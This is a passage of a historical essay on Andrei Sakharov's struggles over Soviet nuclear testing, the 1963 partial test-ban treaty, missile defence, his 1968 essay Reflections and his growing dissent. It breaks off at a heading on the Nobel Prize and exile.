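Sakharov obeyed the order and directed work on the largest bomb ever exploded. Historians at the American Institute of Physics think he trusted Khrushchev too much, because Khrushchev had exposed Stalin's crimes, cleared the names of many of his victims and called for peaceful coexistence with the West. Khrushchev had assured Nehru that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. Less than eight weeks later, on 30 October 1961, an aircraft dropped one of about 50 megatons over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The cloud rose 67 kilometres, and the shock wave went round the Earth three times.

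The full design would have yielded more than 100 megatons. Sakharov decided to halve it, which greatly reduced the fallout while keeping the test's scientific value. His biographers at sakharov.space add that the explosion did not contaminate the environment very heavily because most of its energy came from fusion. That is true of strontium and caesium but not of carbon-14, which Sakharov had shown in 1958 depends only on a bomb's total power. He had also called claims about clean bombs propaganda. At his figure of 6,600 victims per megaton, a 50-megaton bomb would harm 330,000 people over the millennia, as many as he had attributed to the carbon-14 from all tests before his article. The full version, with its additional fission, would have harmed about a million. By his own arithmetic, Sakharov prevented some 670,000 casualties by halving the design and helped to cause the other 330,000.

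In March 1962 the state made Sakharov a Hero of Socialist Labour for the third time, the most the law allowed. Khrushchev pinned on the medal and embraced him. At the Kremlin banquet Sakharov sat between Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, who would succeed Khrushchev two years later. Sakharov's successors in Sarov still count the bomb among his achievements. *Эта работа* (Ilkaev, 2021), an article from the weapons centre for his centenary, lists it beside the designs of 1953 and 1955.

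Max Perutz, a Nobel-winning molecular biologist, reviewed Sakharov's memoirs for the London Review of Books. In the review, *Patriotic Work*, he described Sakharov as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in weapons work for twenty years. "Blindly" cannot be right for the years after 1957, when Sakharov knew better than almost anyone what the tests would do. He kept building bombs while arguing against exploding them, and he believed he could do both from the same position until September 1962, when the ministry tested two nearly identical weapons within days of each other over his protests.

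## The duplicate test of 1962 and the test-ban treaty of 1963

By 1962 Sakharov had argued unsuccessfully against nuclear testing twice, in print on the grounds of fallout and to Khrushchev in the Kremlin on the grounds of diplomacy. In September of that year he asked the ministry to cancel only one explosion, which he thought was unnecessary, and he failed again. Less than a year later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that ended its tests in the atmosphere, after Sakharov had taken a proposal for such a treaty to his minister.

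### Two laboratories and one warhead

The Installation competed with a second weapons centre, NII-1011, in the closed town of Chelyabinsk-70. Its head, Yevgeny Zababakhin, was known to Sakharov's colleagues. Altshuler (2009), in *Andrei Sakharov as a physicist in all facets of his life*, names him among the designers of the 1951 atomic bomb, the first Soviet bomb that was not a copy of the American one. By the autumn of 1962 both centres were designing thermonuclear warheads for missiles. They had separately arrived at similar designs with the same calculated power, and the ministry intended to explode both before choosing one.

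Sakharov thought the second test would achieve nothing that the first had not, and he estimated that it would kill up to 10,000 people for each megaton. He had come to see atmospheric testing as a crime against humanity. In his memoirs, quoted on sakharov.space, he compared it to secretly pouring disease-producing microbes into a city's water supply, and admitted that his associates did not agree. Time magazine reports that he expected the second test to kill hundreds of thousands of people, which at 10,000 deaths per megaton implies a bomb of at least 20 megatons.

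Sakharov went first to Yefim Slavsky, the minister of medium machine building, and argued that the country could drop one of the tests without weakening its defences. Slavsky refused. Sakharov then went to Zababakhin and offered to give up the test planned by the Installation, the laboratory where Sakharov worked, which meant conceding the competition.

NII-1011 exploded its warhead on 25 September. The yield matched the figure that the Installation had calculated for its own device, but the Urals warhead was somewhat heavier, which counted against it with the military. Sakharov's laboratory had apparently won without testing its device. He saw even less reason to go ahead with the second test, but the ministry kept it on the schedule.

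The ministry had a better case than Sakharov acknowledged. The military preferred the lighter warhead, which was now the untested one. Four years earlier Sakharov had asked Kurchatov to help abolish the ministry's rule against accepting untested weapons, and Khrushchev had rejected the whole package. If the rule still applied, the military could not adopt the better design without the second explosion. In his essay for The New York Review of Books, Sakharov called that explosion "actually useless from the technical point of view" and attributed it to bureaucratic interests. The disagreement was about how much a successful test of one device proves about a nearly identical one. Sakharov was better placed than Slavsky to judge that, but an officer who had to rely on the missile might reasonably have wanted proof.

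Sakharov spent several weeks trying to stop the test. On the eve of it he telephoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat," Slavsky replied. Sakharov then reached Khrushchev, who was in Ashkhabad, the capital of Soviet Turkmenistan, that day, and begged him to intervene. The next day he talked to one of Khrushchev's close advisers. By then Slavsky had secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere, and the aircraft had already carried the bomb to its target. The bomb exploded on 27 September, a triumph for the Installation.

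Slavsky's trick suggests that he was not sure of Khrushchev's support, since otherwise he would have had no need to hurry. Khrushchev also seems to have taken the call more seriously than the note of 1961, since one of his advisers was still discussing the matter with Sakharov the next day. But the accounts of the episode give only Sakharov's side of these conversations, which he first published twelve years later, when he was already at odds with the state.

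### Two chairs

When Sakharov learned what had happened, he put his face down on his desk and wept. He later called it the most terrible lesson of his life, that "you can't sit on two chairs at once". The chairs were his roles as a designer whom the ministry trusted, paid and decorated, and as a critic of what his bombs did to people when they exploded. He had believed that being a designer gave him influence he could use as a critic. In September 1962 he used all of it, including a call to the head of the government, to try to stop a single test, and a minister defeated him by changing the timetable.

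In 1961 Sakharov could still tell himself that Khrushchev knew things about foreign policy that a physicist did not. Historians at the American Institute of Physics point out that he could not tell himself this about the duplicate test. The question was domestic and technical, and he knew as much about it as anyone who decided it. This may explain why a test of one warhead among many affected him more than the fifty-megaton bomb, which he had built under protest.

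Sakharov took his work as a weapons designer very seriously. After the fifty-megaton test, he worried that the bomb had no good means of delivery, because bombers are easy to shoot down. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* describes his solution, a giant torpedo that would be fired from a submarine to destroy an enemy port. A nuclear engine that turned water into steam would drive it. He took the idea to a rear admiral named Fomin, who called it "atrocious". Sakharov, who had earlier calculated the harm that a test would do to people thousands of years in the future, was proposing a weapon that would kill a port's inhabitants at once.

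Perutz wrote in the London Review of Books that Sakharov the inventor and Sakharov the human-rights campaigner "hardly seem to have communicated with each other". Sakharov's torpedo proposal fits that view. The duplicate test is evidence against it, because Sakharov used his knowledge as an inventor to judge that the test was pointless, and his conscience made that knowledge unbearable to him.

He resolved to devote himself to ending the tests that harmed people. He did not carry out his threat to resign, and he stayed at the Installation for almost six more years. Although he had learned that he could not sit on two chairs at once, he continued to work on weapons while opposing the tests. His next success depended on his staying, since nobody outside the weapons programme could have called on its minister with a proposal.

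### Why underground explosions blocked a treaty

The three nuclear powers had been negotiating a complete test ban in Geneva since 31 October 1958, but had got stuck on how to detect cheating. Burr and Montford (2003) recount the negotiations from declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides had met to study how to detect tests by sampling the air and by recording sound, electromagnetic signals and tremors in the ground. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris into the wind, which carries it across borders, where other countries can collect it. The debris from a deep underground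 explosion usually stays underground. Distant instruments record a tremor, but a small earthquake produces one too, and inspectors might have to visit the site to be certain which it was.

The Americans wanted international teams to make such visits. Eisenhower also hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev regarded inspection as espionage, but his memoirs suggest that he also wanted to hide Soviet weakness. Inspectors, he wrote, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

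The two sides haggled over the number of inspections. The standard American figure was 20 a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. American officials later thought that eight to ten inspections would deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet side usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. They could not close the remaining gap of two or three inspections, though it made little difference to detection. If inspectors had chosen at random among a hundred tremors, three inspections would have caught a single secret test 3 per cent of the time and five inspections 5 per cent. Inspectors with good instruments would have done better than chance in both cases. Khrushchev objected to having inspectors at all, and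 conservative Republicans in the US Senate wanted a system nobody could evade.

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water removed the dispute over monitoring, because each state could watch for violations with its own equipment. It also stopped the tests that spread radioactive contamination, as Sakharov wanted. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that limiting the agreement to these three environments "would solve both problems (contamination and monitoring)".

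The drawback of a partial ban was that weapons development would continue underground, though the ministry probably saw this as an attraction. Slavsky had refused to give up a single test in September 1962, but a partial ban required him only to move his tests underground, where they cost more.

### Adamsky's memorandum

Viktor Adamsky, a theoretical physicist who worked under Sakharov at the Installation, put this idea to him. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Viktor Adamsky*, he had come to Sarov straight from Moscow University in 1950 and had helped to design the fifty-megaton bomb. He later said of the work, "We felt we were doing our duty. It was very interesting physics." Like Sakharov, he had been thinking about the limits of that duty. Both had been moved by "My Trial as a War Criminal", a story by Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear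 chain reaction.

According to sakharov.space, Adamsky told Sakharov in the spring of 1963 that the way out of the deadlock was to ban tests in the three environments that others could monitor. He thought such a ban was now possible if the Soviet Union took the initiative, and he set this out in a memorandum addressed to Khrushchev. Calling for a Soviet initiative was shrewd, because Khrushchev had already refused the same arrangement when the Americans offered it and could now accept it as a Soviet proposal.

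Sakharov used his name and connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. He went to see Slavsky, who was staying at a government sanatorium outside Moscow with a deputy foreign minister. The diplomat's presence was lucky, because weapons scientists did not normally meet with diplomats, and a test ban was as much the diplomats' business as the ministry's. Sakharov had threatened Slavsky with his resignation only a few months earlier, but now he asked for the minister's help and got it, or at least met no obstruction.

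The date of the visit to the sanatorium is uncertain. In 1974 Sakharov placed it in 1962, a year earlier than the date given on sakharov.space, and he credited the idea only to "one of my friends". He may have left out Adamsky's name because Adamsky was still doing secret work. Adamsky published his own account, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1990s, and he too wrote that fear of the medical effects of fallout had motivated him and his colleagues. The two men agree on the substance, but they were friends and colleagues and had decades to compare memories. Neither account shows whether Khrushchev read the memorandum.

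In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev offered a ban in the three environments and vaguely linked it to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Kennedy was already sending Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat, to Moscow for test-ban talks. An American staff paper of that summer, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, records that after the speech Harriman's mission "took on added significance" and officials gave the partial ban much more serious attention.

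Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, gave little more than token support to the non-aggression pact and concentrated on the treaty, which took them ten days. According to Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*, they and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, initialled the text at 7.15 p.m. Moscow time on 25 July. The three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Negotiators had spent almost five years on the complete ban, but they finished the partial one quickly because it left out the question of inspectors.

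### Who changed Khrushchev's mind

The partial ban was an old idea by 1963. Eisenhower had proposed starting with the most harmful tests, and the United States had raised a ban in the three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a broader treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on those. Then on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit at which the leaders might have settled the treaty failed.

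In September 1961 Khrushchev rejected a Western proposal to ban atmospheric tests as a "dishonest deal", according to a summary of his reply in an American government chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD. He said the Americans had been preparing to test underground and would go on improving their weapons there while the Soviet Union fell behind. This was a real military objection, but he had less reason to press it by 1963, because his designers had completed two years of very large explosions in the atmosphere. That plausibly explains his change of mind, though he is not known to have given it as a reason.

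Khrushchev claimed the proposal as his own. "We have made this proposal before", he said in East Berlin, and he blamed the West for spoiling it by demanding inspections. Akalovsky, an American negotiator, gives this claim a little support in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections. He says that in 1957 the Soviet side kept pressing for a permanent ban on atmospheric testing, although he believed that "Deep down they didn't" want one. Whoever had the idea first, the Soviet leadership had known of it for years before Adamsky wrote it down. The epigraph of Altshuler's lecture is a motto of Sakharov's, "Non-realized idea is not an idea yet", and by that standard the physicists' contribution must have been the timing of their proposal.

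The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments keener to reach an agreement, but it affected this treaty more slowly and less directly than accounts tend to imply. After the crisis, Khrushchev first renewed his offer of two or three inspections, a step toward a complete ban. When the talks on that ban failed, he irritably told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were trying "to introduce spies into USSR". Burr and Montford find that he rejected a limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963. More than six months passed between the crisis and his change of position, so fear of war cannot fully explain the change.

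In those few weeks Khrushchev was exchanging secret messages with Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. In June Kennedy gave a speech at American University calling for an end to Cold War hostility, and Khrushchev praised it as the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also coming to a head, and Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy while Harriman was there negotiating. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese as the only nation refusing to cooperate. The evidence for this is Harriman's own impression, and it does not fit easily with Khrushchev's response when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese bomb. Khrushchev was unresponsive and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. He was more openly worried about West Germany and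 about an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West European crews.

If Adamsky wrote in the spring of 1963, his memorandum reached the leadership just as Khrushchev was changing his position, and it may have helped to persuade him. If Sakharov's earlier date is right, Khrushchev kept refusing for months after the physicists made their case, and agreed only once the political situation had improved. The later date looks more likely, because Adamsky's argument that the time was ripe makes more sense after the Cuban missile crisis than before it.

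The institutions that commemorate Sakharov claim much more for him. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, an online exhibition at Sakharov.space, says the breakthrough came "only after Sakharov was able to convince Khrushchev". The American Institute of Physics also credits him with finally convincing the Soviet leaders. But Sakharov described a conversation with Slavsky and a deputy foreign minister, and he never claimed to have spoken to Khrushchev about the treaty. He wrote in 1974 only that "It is possible that my initiative was of help". Burr and Montford explain the Soviet change of mind without mentioning Soviet physicists, though American documents are unlikely to have recorded a memorandum sent from Sarov to the Kremlin.

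Sakharov's own modest version is the most convincing. Khrushchev had an American offer, wanted an agreement and could not bring himself to accept inspectors, so he would probably have arrived at a partial ban fairly soon anyway. The physicists, as his own bomb designers, could assure him that he could accept one, and they may have saved some months. Concern about fallout had moved Adamsky and Sakharov, but it does not appear to have moved Khrushchev much. According to the Soviet minutes, which the University of Maryland Digital Archive holds, he told U Thant, the UN secretary-general, shortly before the signing that humanity must either use its accumulated nuclear weapons in a destructive war or look for agreements. Harriman, by contrast, had talked about relieving people's fears of contamination after he initialled the text.

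Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved "hundreds of thousands, possibly millions" of lives. This is cautious by his own estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton. The nuclear powers exploded an average of about 63 megatons a year between 1958 and 1962, which comes to more than 600,000 victims for each year of testing. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, but the three signatories, which had produced nearly all of the fallout, stopped. They continued to design weapons, however. Burr and Montford judge the treaty a significant success for public health but a failure as arms control, because it made underground tests routine and so furthered the arms race.

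The treaty gave Sakharov a reason to stay at the Installation. The American Institute of Physics quotes his recollection that his presence there might prove "decisively important" in some future crisis. In the autumn of 1963 he also began to work seriously on pure science again.

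## From the 1967 letter on missile defence to dissent and exile, 1967 to 1986

In 1967 Sakharov tried to use his position at the Installation to influence policy on missile defence, but the ministry had already begun to punish him for his interest in politics.

According to sakharov.space's *The Turning Point*, Sakharov made his first statement on a general political question in February 1966, when he and 24 other prominent scientists and cultural figures wrote to the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to oppose any rehabilitation of Stalin. In September he objected to a new article of the criminal code that punished "false fabrications" about the Soviet state. On 5 December he stood bareheaded for a minute beside the Pushkin monument in Moscow, in silent support of political prisoners. He later realised that about half of the few dozen people there were KGB officers. In February 1967 he wrote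 to Brezhnev asking for the release of four young people arrested for producing samizdat, and told nobody else about the letter.

Slavsky, still his minister, soon told a meeting of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician, and that the ministry would take measures. It removed him from one of his posts and cut his salary by almost half, though he remained deputy scientific director of the Installation. In the same year Sakharov telephoned Brezhnev about a cellulose plant that threatened to pollute Lake Baikal. Brezhnev avoided the subject, and the two never spoke again.

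### The letter and the unpublished article

The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and the United States wanted both countries to give up such defences. In June 1967 President Johnson pressed the idea on Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, who saw nothing wrong with weapons that protect people. Sakharov agreed with the Americans. On 21 July he sent the Soviet leadership a secret nine-page letter, with two technical appendices, urging them to "take the Americans at their word" and agree to a "bilateral rejection" of missile defence. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, quotes the letter in the International Luxembourg Forum's *The Intellectual Legacy of Academician Andrei Sakharov* (2020).

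Sakharov's technical argument, which he repeated in public the following year, was that missiles with thermonuclear warheads are enormously destructive, fairly cheap and very difficult to stop. One warhead can destroy a city, so a defender has to stop nearly all of them, while an attacker can add missiles to overwhelm the defence. He thought missile defences would therefore start a new arms race, which would make nuclear war much more likely. He told the leaders that a moratorium would benefit the Soviet Union as well as the United States. He wrote as a technical adviser with Soviet interests in mind, much as he had in his 1961 note to Khrushchev.

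Elena Bonner, the human-rights activist Sakharov married in 1972, wrote in a letter to a newspaper editor, Bonner (1999), *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, that he would have allowed an exception to a ban on missile defence. He would have accepted a limited system able to stop one missile or a few, fired by what she called an outlaw regime. The term may be hers, since American politicians were debating such a system when she wrote. A defence that small would leave deterrence intact. If a country had 100 missiles left after a surprise attack, a shield that could stop three of them would still let 97 through. But a rival cannot be sure a small system will stay small.

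Sakharov enclosed a ten-page article with the letter and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper. He said it would help American scientists restrain their country's hawks. This was a sensible aim, because Americans who opposed missile defence were struggling to explain why their country should go without a system while the Soviet Union built one. But American readers might well have taken an article in the Soviet press for propaganda. The Soviet leaders also had an objection, since one of their weapons designers would have been publicly criticising a system the government was building.

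The Central Committee refused to let Sakharov start a public discussion, and Perry says that the government ignored the letter itself. He was used to defeat, but Khrushchev had at least responded to him in 1958 and 1961. After the refusal, he could make his argument in public only by publishing without permission.

### The same argument behind closed doors

American physicists had been making the same case to Soviet colleagues for three years. They proposed a treaty to limit missile defences in 1964, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989). William Foster, who ran the American arms-control agency, made a similar approach to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, over lunch on 16 January 1964. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster said that both countries could renounce large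 missile-defence systems, and that one would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

The Soviet scientists most involved were Lev Artsimovich, who headed the fusion programme and had signed the physicists' letter to Beria in 1952, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences. In late 1966 Millionshchikov thought he could invite a group of Americans to Moscow to discuss missiles, but he could not get clearance and blamed the fighting in Vietnam. An intelligence report in the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) covers his efforts over the next year. In the summer of 1967 he said the talks were urgent but the way was not yet clear. By the autumn he had permission, which a colleague said had come "from the top". The Soviet press would not mention the meeting, because Millionshchikov feared that China would use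 it for propaganda.

The CIA had not evaluated this report but added an informal comment to it. According to the comment, Soviet scientists generally favoured talks and had said several times that their main obstacle was the Soviet military, which seemed to have privileged access to Kosygin. If this was right, the scientists were on one side of an argument inside the Soviet government, and their side was gaining ground in 1967. The leadership approved a private discussion of missile defence within months of refusing to let Sakharov discuss it publicly.

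The visitors met their hosts at the House of Scientists in Moscow on 28–30 December. Among the visitors were the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, Kennedy's former science adviser Jerome Wiesner, the engineer Jack Ruina, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The hosts included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich, Pyotr Kapitsa, and A. P. Vinogradov, one of the four men who had drafted the 1954 warning that nuclear war could end all life. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records what they said.

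Doty said that mutual deterrence had worked so far, but that each side estimated the other's strength cautiously and tended to overreact, and that missile defence made this worse. As an example, Ruina said the United States was developing missiles with several warheads, largely so that some would get through Soviet defences. Such missiles could also hit more targets, so Soviet planners might reasonably see them as first-strike weapons. The defence around Moscow was therefore encouraging the United States to build a weapon that would make Moscow less secure. Ruina also explained that the thin system the United States had announced in September was meant to defend against a small nuclear power such as China and would not stop a Soviet attack.

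Wiesner had once proposed that each country keep only 100 to 200 missiles. He warned that defences would be most unsettling at such low numbers, though at zero they might be useful against a few hidden missiles. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineering specialist, doubted that they would be useful at zero, because states that gave up offensive missiles might use their defensive ones to attack. Kapitsa asked why the Americans praised their own missile submarines as safe from attack but worried about mobile land-based Soviet missiles. Rathjens, another of the Americans, replied that observers can count submarines under construction, by satellite and other means, but small mobile missiles are harder to see.

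The Soviet participants had been arguing that states should limit offensive and defensive weapons together. The historian Vladimir Khvostov said he was very pleased to hear the Americans now discussing both, quite a change from what they had said at a 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India. Wiesner admitted that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence. On missile defence, the record of this meeting supports the usual later account of American physicists teaching Soviet ones, but the Americans had also moved towards the Soviet position on how to negotiate.

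Kapitsa said in the strongest terms that the Vietnam War was an obstacle between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said that all the Soviet participants agreed. Even so, Millionshchikov thought the talks had made definite progress.

### Who persuaded the Soviet leadership

The Soviet Union agreed in June 1968 to negotiate with the United States on missiles, and the two governments announced the talks on 1 July. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks until late 1969. Brezhnev and Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972.

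Nobody has shown that Sakharov's advice influenced the decision. Bonner, who had every reason to credit him, wrote that no evidence had appeared that his 1968 essay was instrumental. The dates support her, since the essay first appeared abroad on 6 July 1968, after Moscow had agreed to talk. The leadership had his 1967 letter in its files, and by June it had copies of the essay too. But the Soviet government needed to hear the argument from people it was still willing to consult, and it was becoming less willing to consult Sakharov.

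The Soviet physicists who met the Americans have a better claim to have influenced their government. Von Hippel writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped to change its position. In 1983 Velikhov's Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group, recalling that Americans had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) adds that Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation in 1983, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. It is fairly well established that American physicists changed their Soviet colleagues' minds, but much less clear that those colleagues then changed the government's mind.

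In a 1972 report to the Academy, quoted in a presentation at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among six agreements that he said had come out of Pugwash proposals. The others included the 1963 test-ban treaty and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He was reporting on the achievements of a movement he helped to lead, and he could hardly have shown that it caused all six.

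The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that Soviet members of Pugwash influenced their government. Rani tested his argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and found only weak positive evidence of that influence. Rani thought it about as likely that the leaders would have accepted limits anyway as that the scientists' concerns were important in swaying them. If the scientists did influence the leaders, it was because the leaders were already strongly inclined to agree. In a later exchange with readers, Rani suggested that the Soviet side might not have proposed such strict limits without the discussions, though the two governments might still have bargained their way to a treaty.

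American motives support the same conclusion. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat. Kissinger, now national security adviser, defended it to Congress on those grounds. He had heard Doty's explanation in Moscow and did not need persuading, but he accepted limits on defence for reasons of power, not because a physicist had shown that defence was futile.

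The private talks most likely gave Soviet negotiators a reason to want strict limits on missile defence, once their leaders had decided for other reasons to negotiate. Sakharov had the same argument as Artsimovich and at least as much technical authority, but he wanted to make it to newspaper readers, while Artsimovich made it in private to people the leadership had approved. The treaty that came into force allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, later reduced to one site. This let the Soviet Union keep the system around Moscow and was fairly close to the exception Sakharov had suggested.

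### *Reflections*

Early in 1968 Sakharov began *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, an essay for a wide public. In *Sakharov*, extracts from his memoirs printed by TIME, he wrote that he felt "a growing compulsion to speak out" because of his part in the hydrogen bomb, his special knowledge of thermonuclear war, his struggle over testing and his familiarity with the Soviet system. Reformers in Czechoslovakia were abolishing censorship that spring, and he hoped the Soviet Union might follow.

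Sakharov argued that humanity faced several dangers at once: nuclear war, famine, environmental damage, uncontrolled population growth and what he called dogmatic distortion of reality. He believed that the division of the world into two hostile systems prevented anyone from dealing with these dangers, so socialism and capitalism should gradually converge, each taking the best features of the other. The result would be a democratic, pluralistic society, run on scientific lines, that helped poor countries and looked after the Earth. He wanted the Soviet Union to expose Stalin's crimes in full. He also repeated his rejected argument of 1967 and called for a moratorium on building missile defences.

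Intellectual freedom was central to Sakharov's argument. By this he meant the freedom to obtain and pass on information, to debate without fear, and to think without pressure from officials or prejudice. He believed that only these freedoms could stop demagogues from using mass myths to set up a dictatorship. His own experience lent this view some support, since he had watched leaders decide on tests and missile defences without allowing public criticism.

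Sakharov admitted that the programme was "somewhat utopian". The idea of convergence has aged badly, because the Soviet system collapsed instead of converging with capitalism. It is also unclear how a society can be both scientifically managed and democratic when voters disagree with the scientists. In October 1980 Sakharov still called peaceful convergence the main condition for avoiding nuclear catastrophe. His son-in-law Efrem Yankelevich later put that passage at the head of an essay on Sakharov's thought.

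Sakharov did not hide the essay, and a secretary at the Installation typed it. In April he gave a copy to the historian Roy Medvedev, who planned to make a dozen or more carbon copies and warned him that some might end up abroad. Sakharov replied that he had taken that into account. They held this conversation in writing because they assumed the KGB was listening. By the end of May the KGB had the text, and its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent it to members of the Central Committee.

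Andropov was very worried that the essay would reach the West, and he asked Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, to make Sakharov withdraw it. Khariton and Sakharov travelled to Sarov in June in Khariton's private railway carriage. Sakharov suggested that Khariton read the essay first. The next morning Khariton told him it was awful. Sakharov asked if he meant the style, and according to *Sakharov*, Khariton replied, "No, not the style. It's the content that's awful!" Sakharov said that the essay expressed his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw it. He then sent a copy to Brezhnev himself.

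In mid-June the dissident Andrei Amalrik gave the essay to a Dutch correspondent, and the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* printed the first part of an abridged translation on 6 July. According to sakharov.space, Ray Anderson of *The New York Times* published a summary on 11 July while his newspaper checked that the text was genuine. The full translation followed on 22 July. Sakharov had learned of the publication from a foreign radio station on 10 July and was deeply satisfied. The next morning, on what proved to be his last day of work there, he went to his office, told Khariton, and left for Moscow two hours later.

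In late July Slavsky called Sakharov in and offered him a way out if he would declare that the foreign publication had happened without his permission and did not reflect his views. Sakharov refused. Slavsky also pointed out that Sakharov had attacked the privileges of the leaders while enjoying the same privileges himself. This was true, and it may have troubled Sakharov, since he gave his savings to a cancer hospital and the Soviet Red Cross after his first wife died in 1969. The ministry kept him away from the Installation from July, and he dated the formal loss of his clearance to August. He later took a research post in Moscow at his old physics institute.

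Publishers printed more than 18 million copies of *Reflections* in 1968 and 1969. Von Hippel, then a young physicist, was excited to read a call for cooperation from inside the Soviet weapons complex, as he recalls in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (2017). Sakharov thought that Western liberals liked the essay because it expressed their own views from behind the Iron Curtain, while conservatives liked its criticism of Soviet society. His 1958 article had made a similar appeal to conscience, but almost nobody outside the field read it. *Reflections* succeeded partly because he published it against his government's wishes, but doing so also meant he could no longer advise the government.

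### Writing to leaders who no longer answered

In March 1970 Sakharov tried once more to persuade the leadership from a loyal position. He, Medvedev and the physicist Valentin Turchin wrote to Brezhnev and other Soviet leaders, calling for open debate about making the country democratic. They proposed 14 reforms, including the release of people imprisoned for their beliefs, an independent judiciary and free elections. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation calls the letter's tone academic. They argued mainly on practical grounds, as Sakharov had on missile defence, that without democracy the Soviet Union would fall further behind in technology, education and health care.

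The authorities answered with searches and harassment. Medvedev lost his job, and Turchin eventually had to leave the country. The Foundation points out that Gorbachev's reforms echoed the letter 15 years later, and the three men were right about technology. But Gorbachev had plenty of other evidence of economic failure by then, so the resemblance does not show that he was following their advice.

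In November Sakharov founded a Committee on Human Rights in Moscow with two other physicists, Valery Chalidze and Andrei Tverdokhlebov. Dissidents began asking him to sign their appeals, and he stood outside courtrooms during their trials. His fame as a designer of the hydrogen bomb protected him. Time wrote then that the Soviet state could dismiss writers and artists who complained, or send them to asylums and prisons, but found it much harder to do this to an honoured scientist who belonged to the establishment.

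The Stalin Digital Archive lists two memoranda in which Andropov, the head of the KGB, recommended that a Party leader meet Sakharov. Andropov had Sakharov under surveillance and had tried to suppress his essay, but he seems to have thought that a conversation might contain him. Sakharov did not meet the head of the Party again until January 1988, when Gorbachev received him.

### The forty academicians

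Sakharov turned increasingly to foreign journalists. In 1973 he told Olle Stenholm, a Swedish radio reporter, that people need ideals even when they see no way to achieve them, since without ideals there is no hope. He appealed to the world on behalf of dissidents the state had locked up in psychiatric hospitals. In August a deputy prosecutor warned him to stop, and he responded by calling a press conference for foreign correspondents.

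On 29 August *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, printed a letter in which forty members of the Academy accused Sakharov of helping opponents of better relations between East and West. Newspapers across the country then published denunciations from other scientists, writers and workers. The letter targeted Sakharov's reputation as an advocate of peace by presenting him as an obstacle to it.

Khariton and Vinogradov signed. Khariton had worked with Sakharov for almost twenty years and still treated him courteously, but he ran the Installation, and the state could have made him choose between signing and keeping his post. He may also have meant it, having told Sakharov in the railway carriage that he disagreed with his ideas. Both men had spent their careers giving advice in confidence, and a colleague who took his disagreements to the foreign press threatened that way of working.

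Kapitsa did not sign the academicians' letter denouncing Sakharov. Unlike Khariton, who signed, he was famous abroad, and his institute did not depend on military secrets. He kept the institute after refusing, so at least some academicians could say no without losing their positions. Turchin, who was much less eminent, went further and defended Sakharov in public, and he lost his job.

Scientists abroad could defend Sakharov at less risk. In September Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned his Soviet counterpart by cable that harassing Sakharov would damage scientific cooperation between the two countries. The press campaign died down that month. The Soviet leadership wanted American technology and better relations with Washington, so it had reason to heed the warning, though it may have had other reasons to stop.

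The Academy never expelled Sakharov. Its members voted by secret ballot, and the leadership could not be certain of winning a vote against him. He therefore kept the title of academician and its monthly payment, even after the state took away his medals and prizes.

### The Nobel Prize and exile

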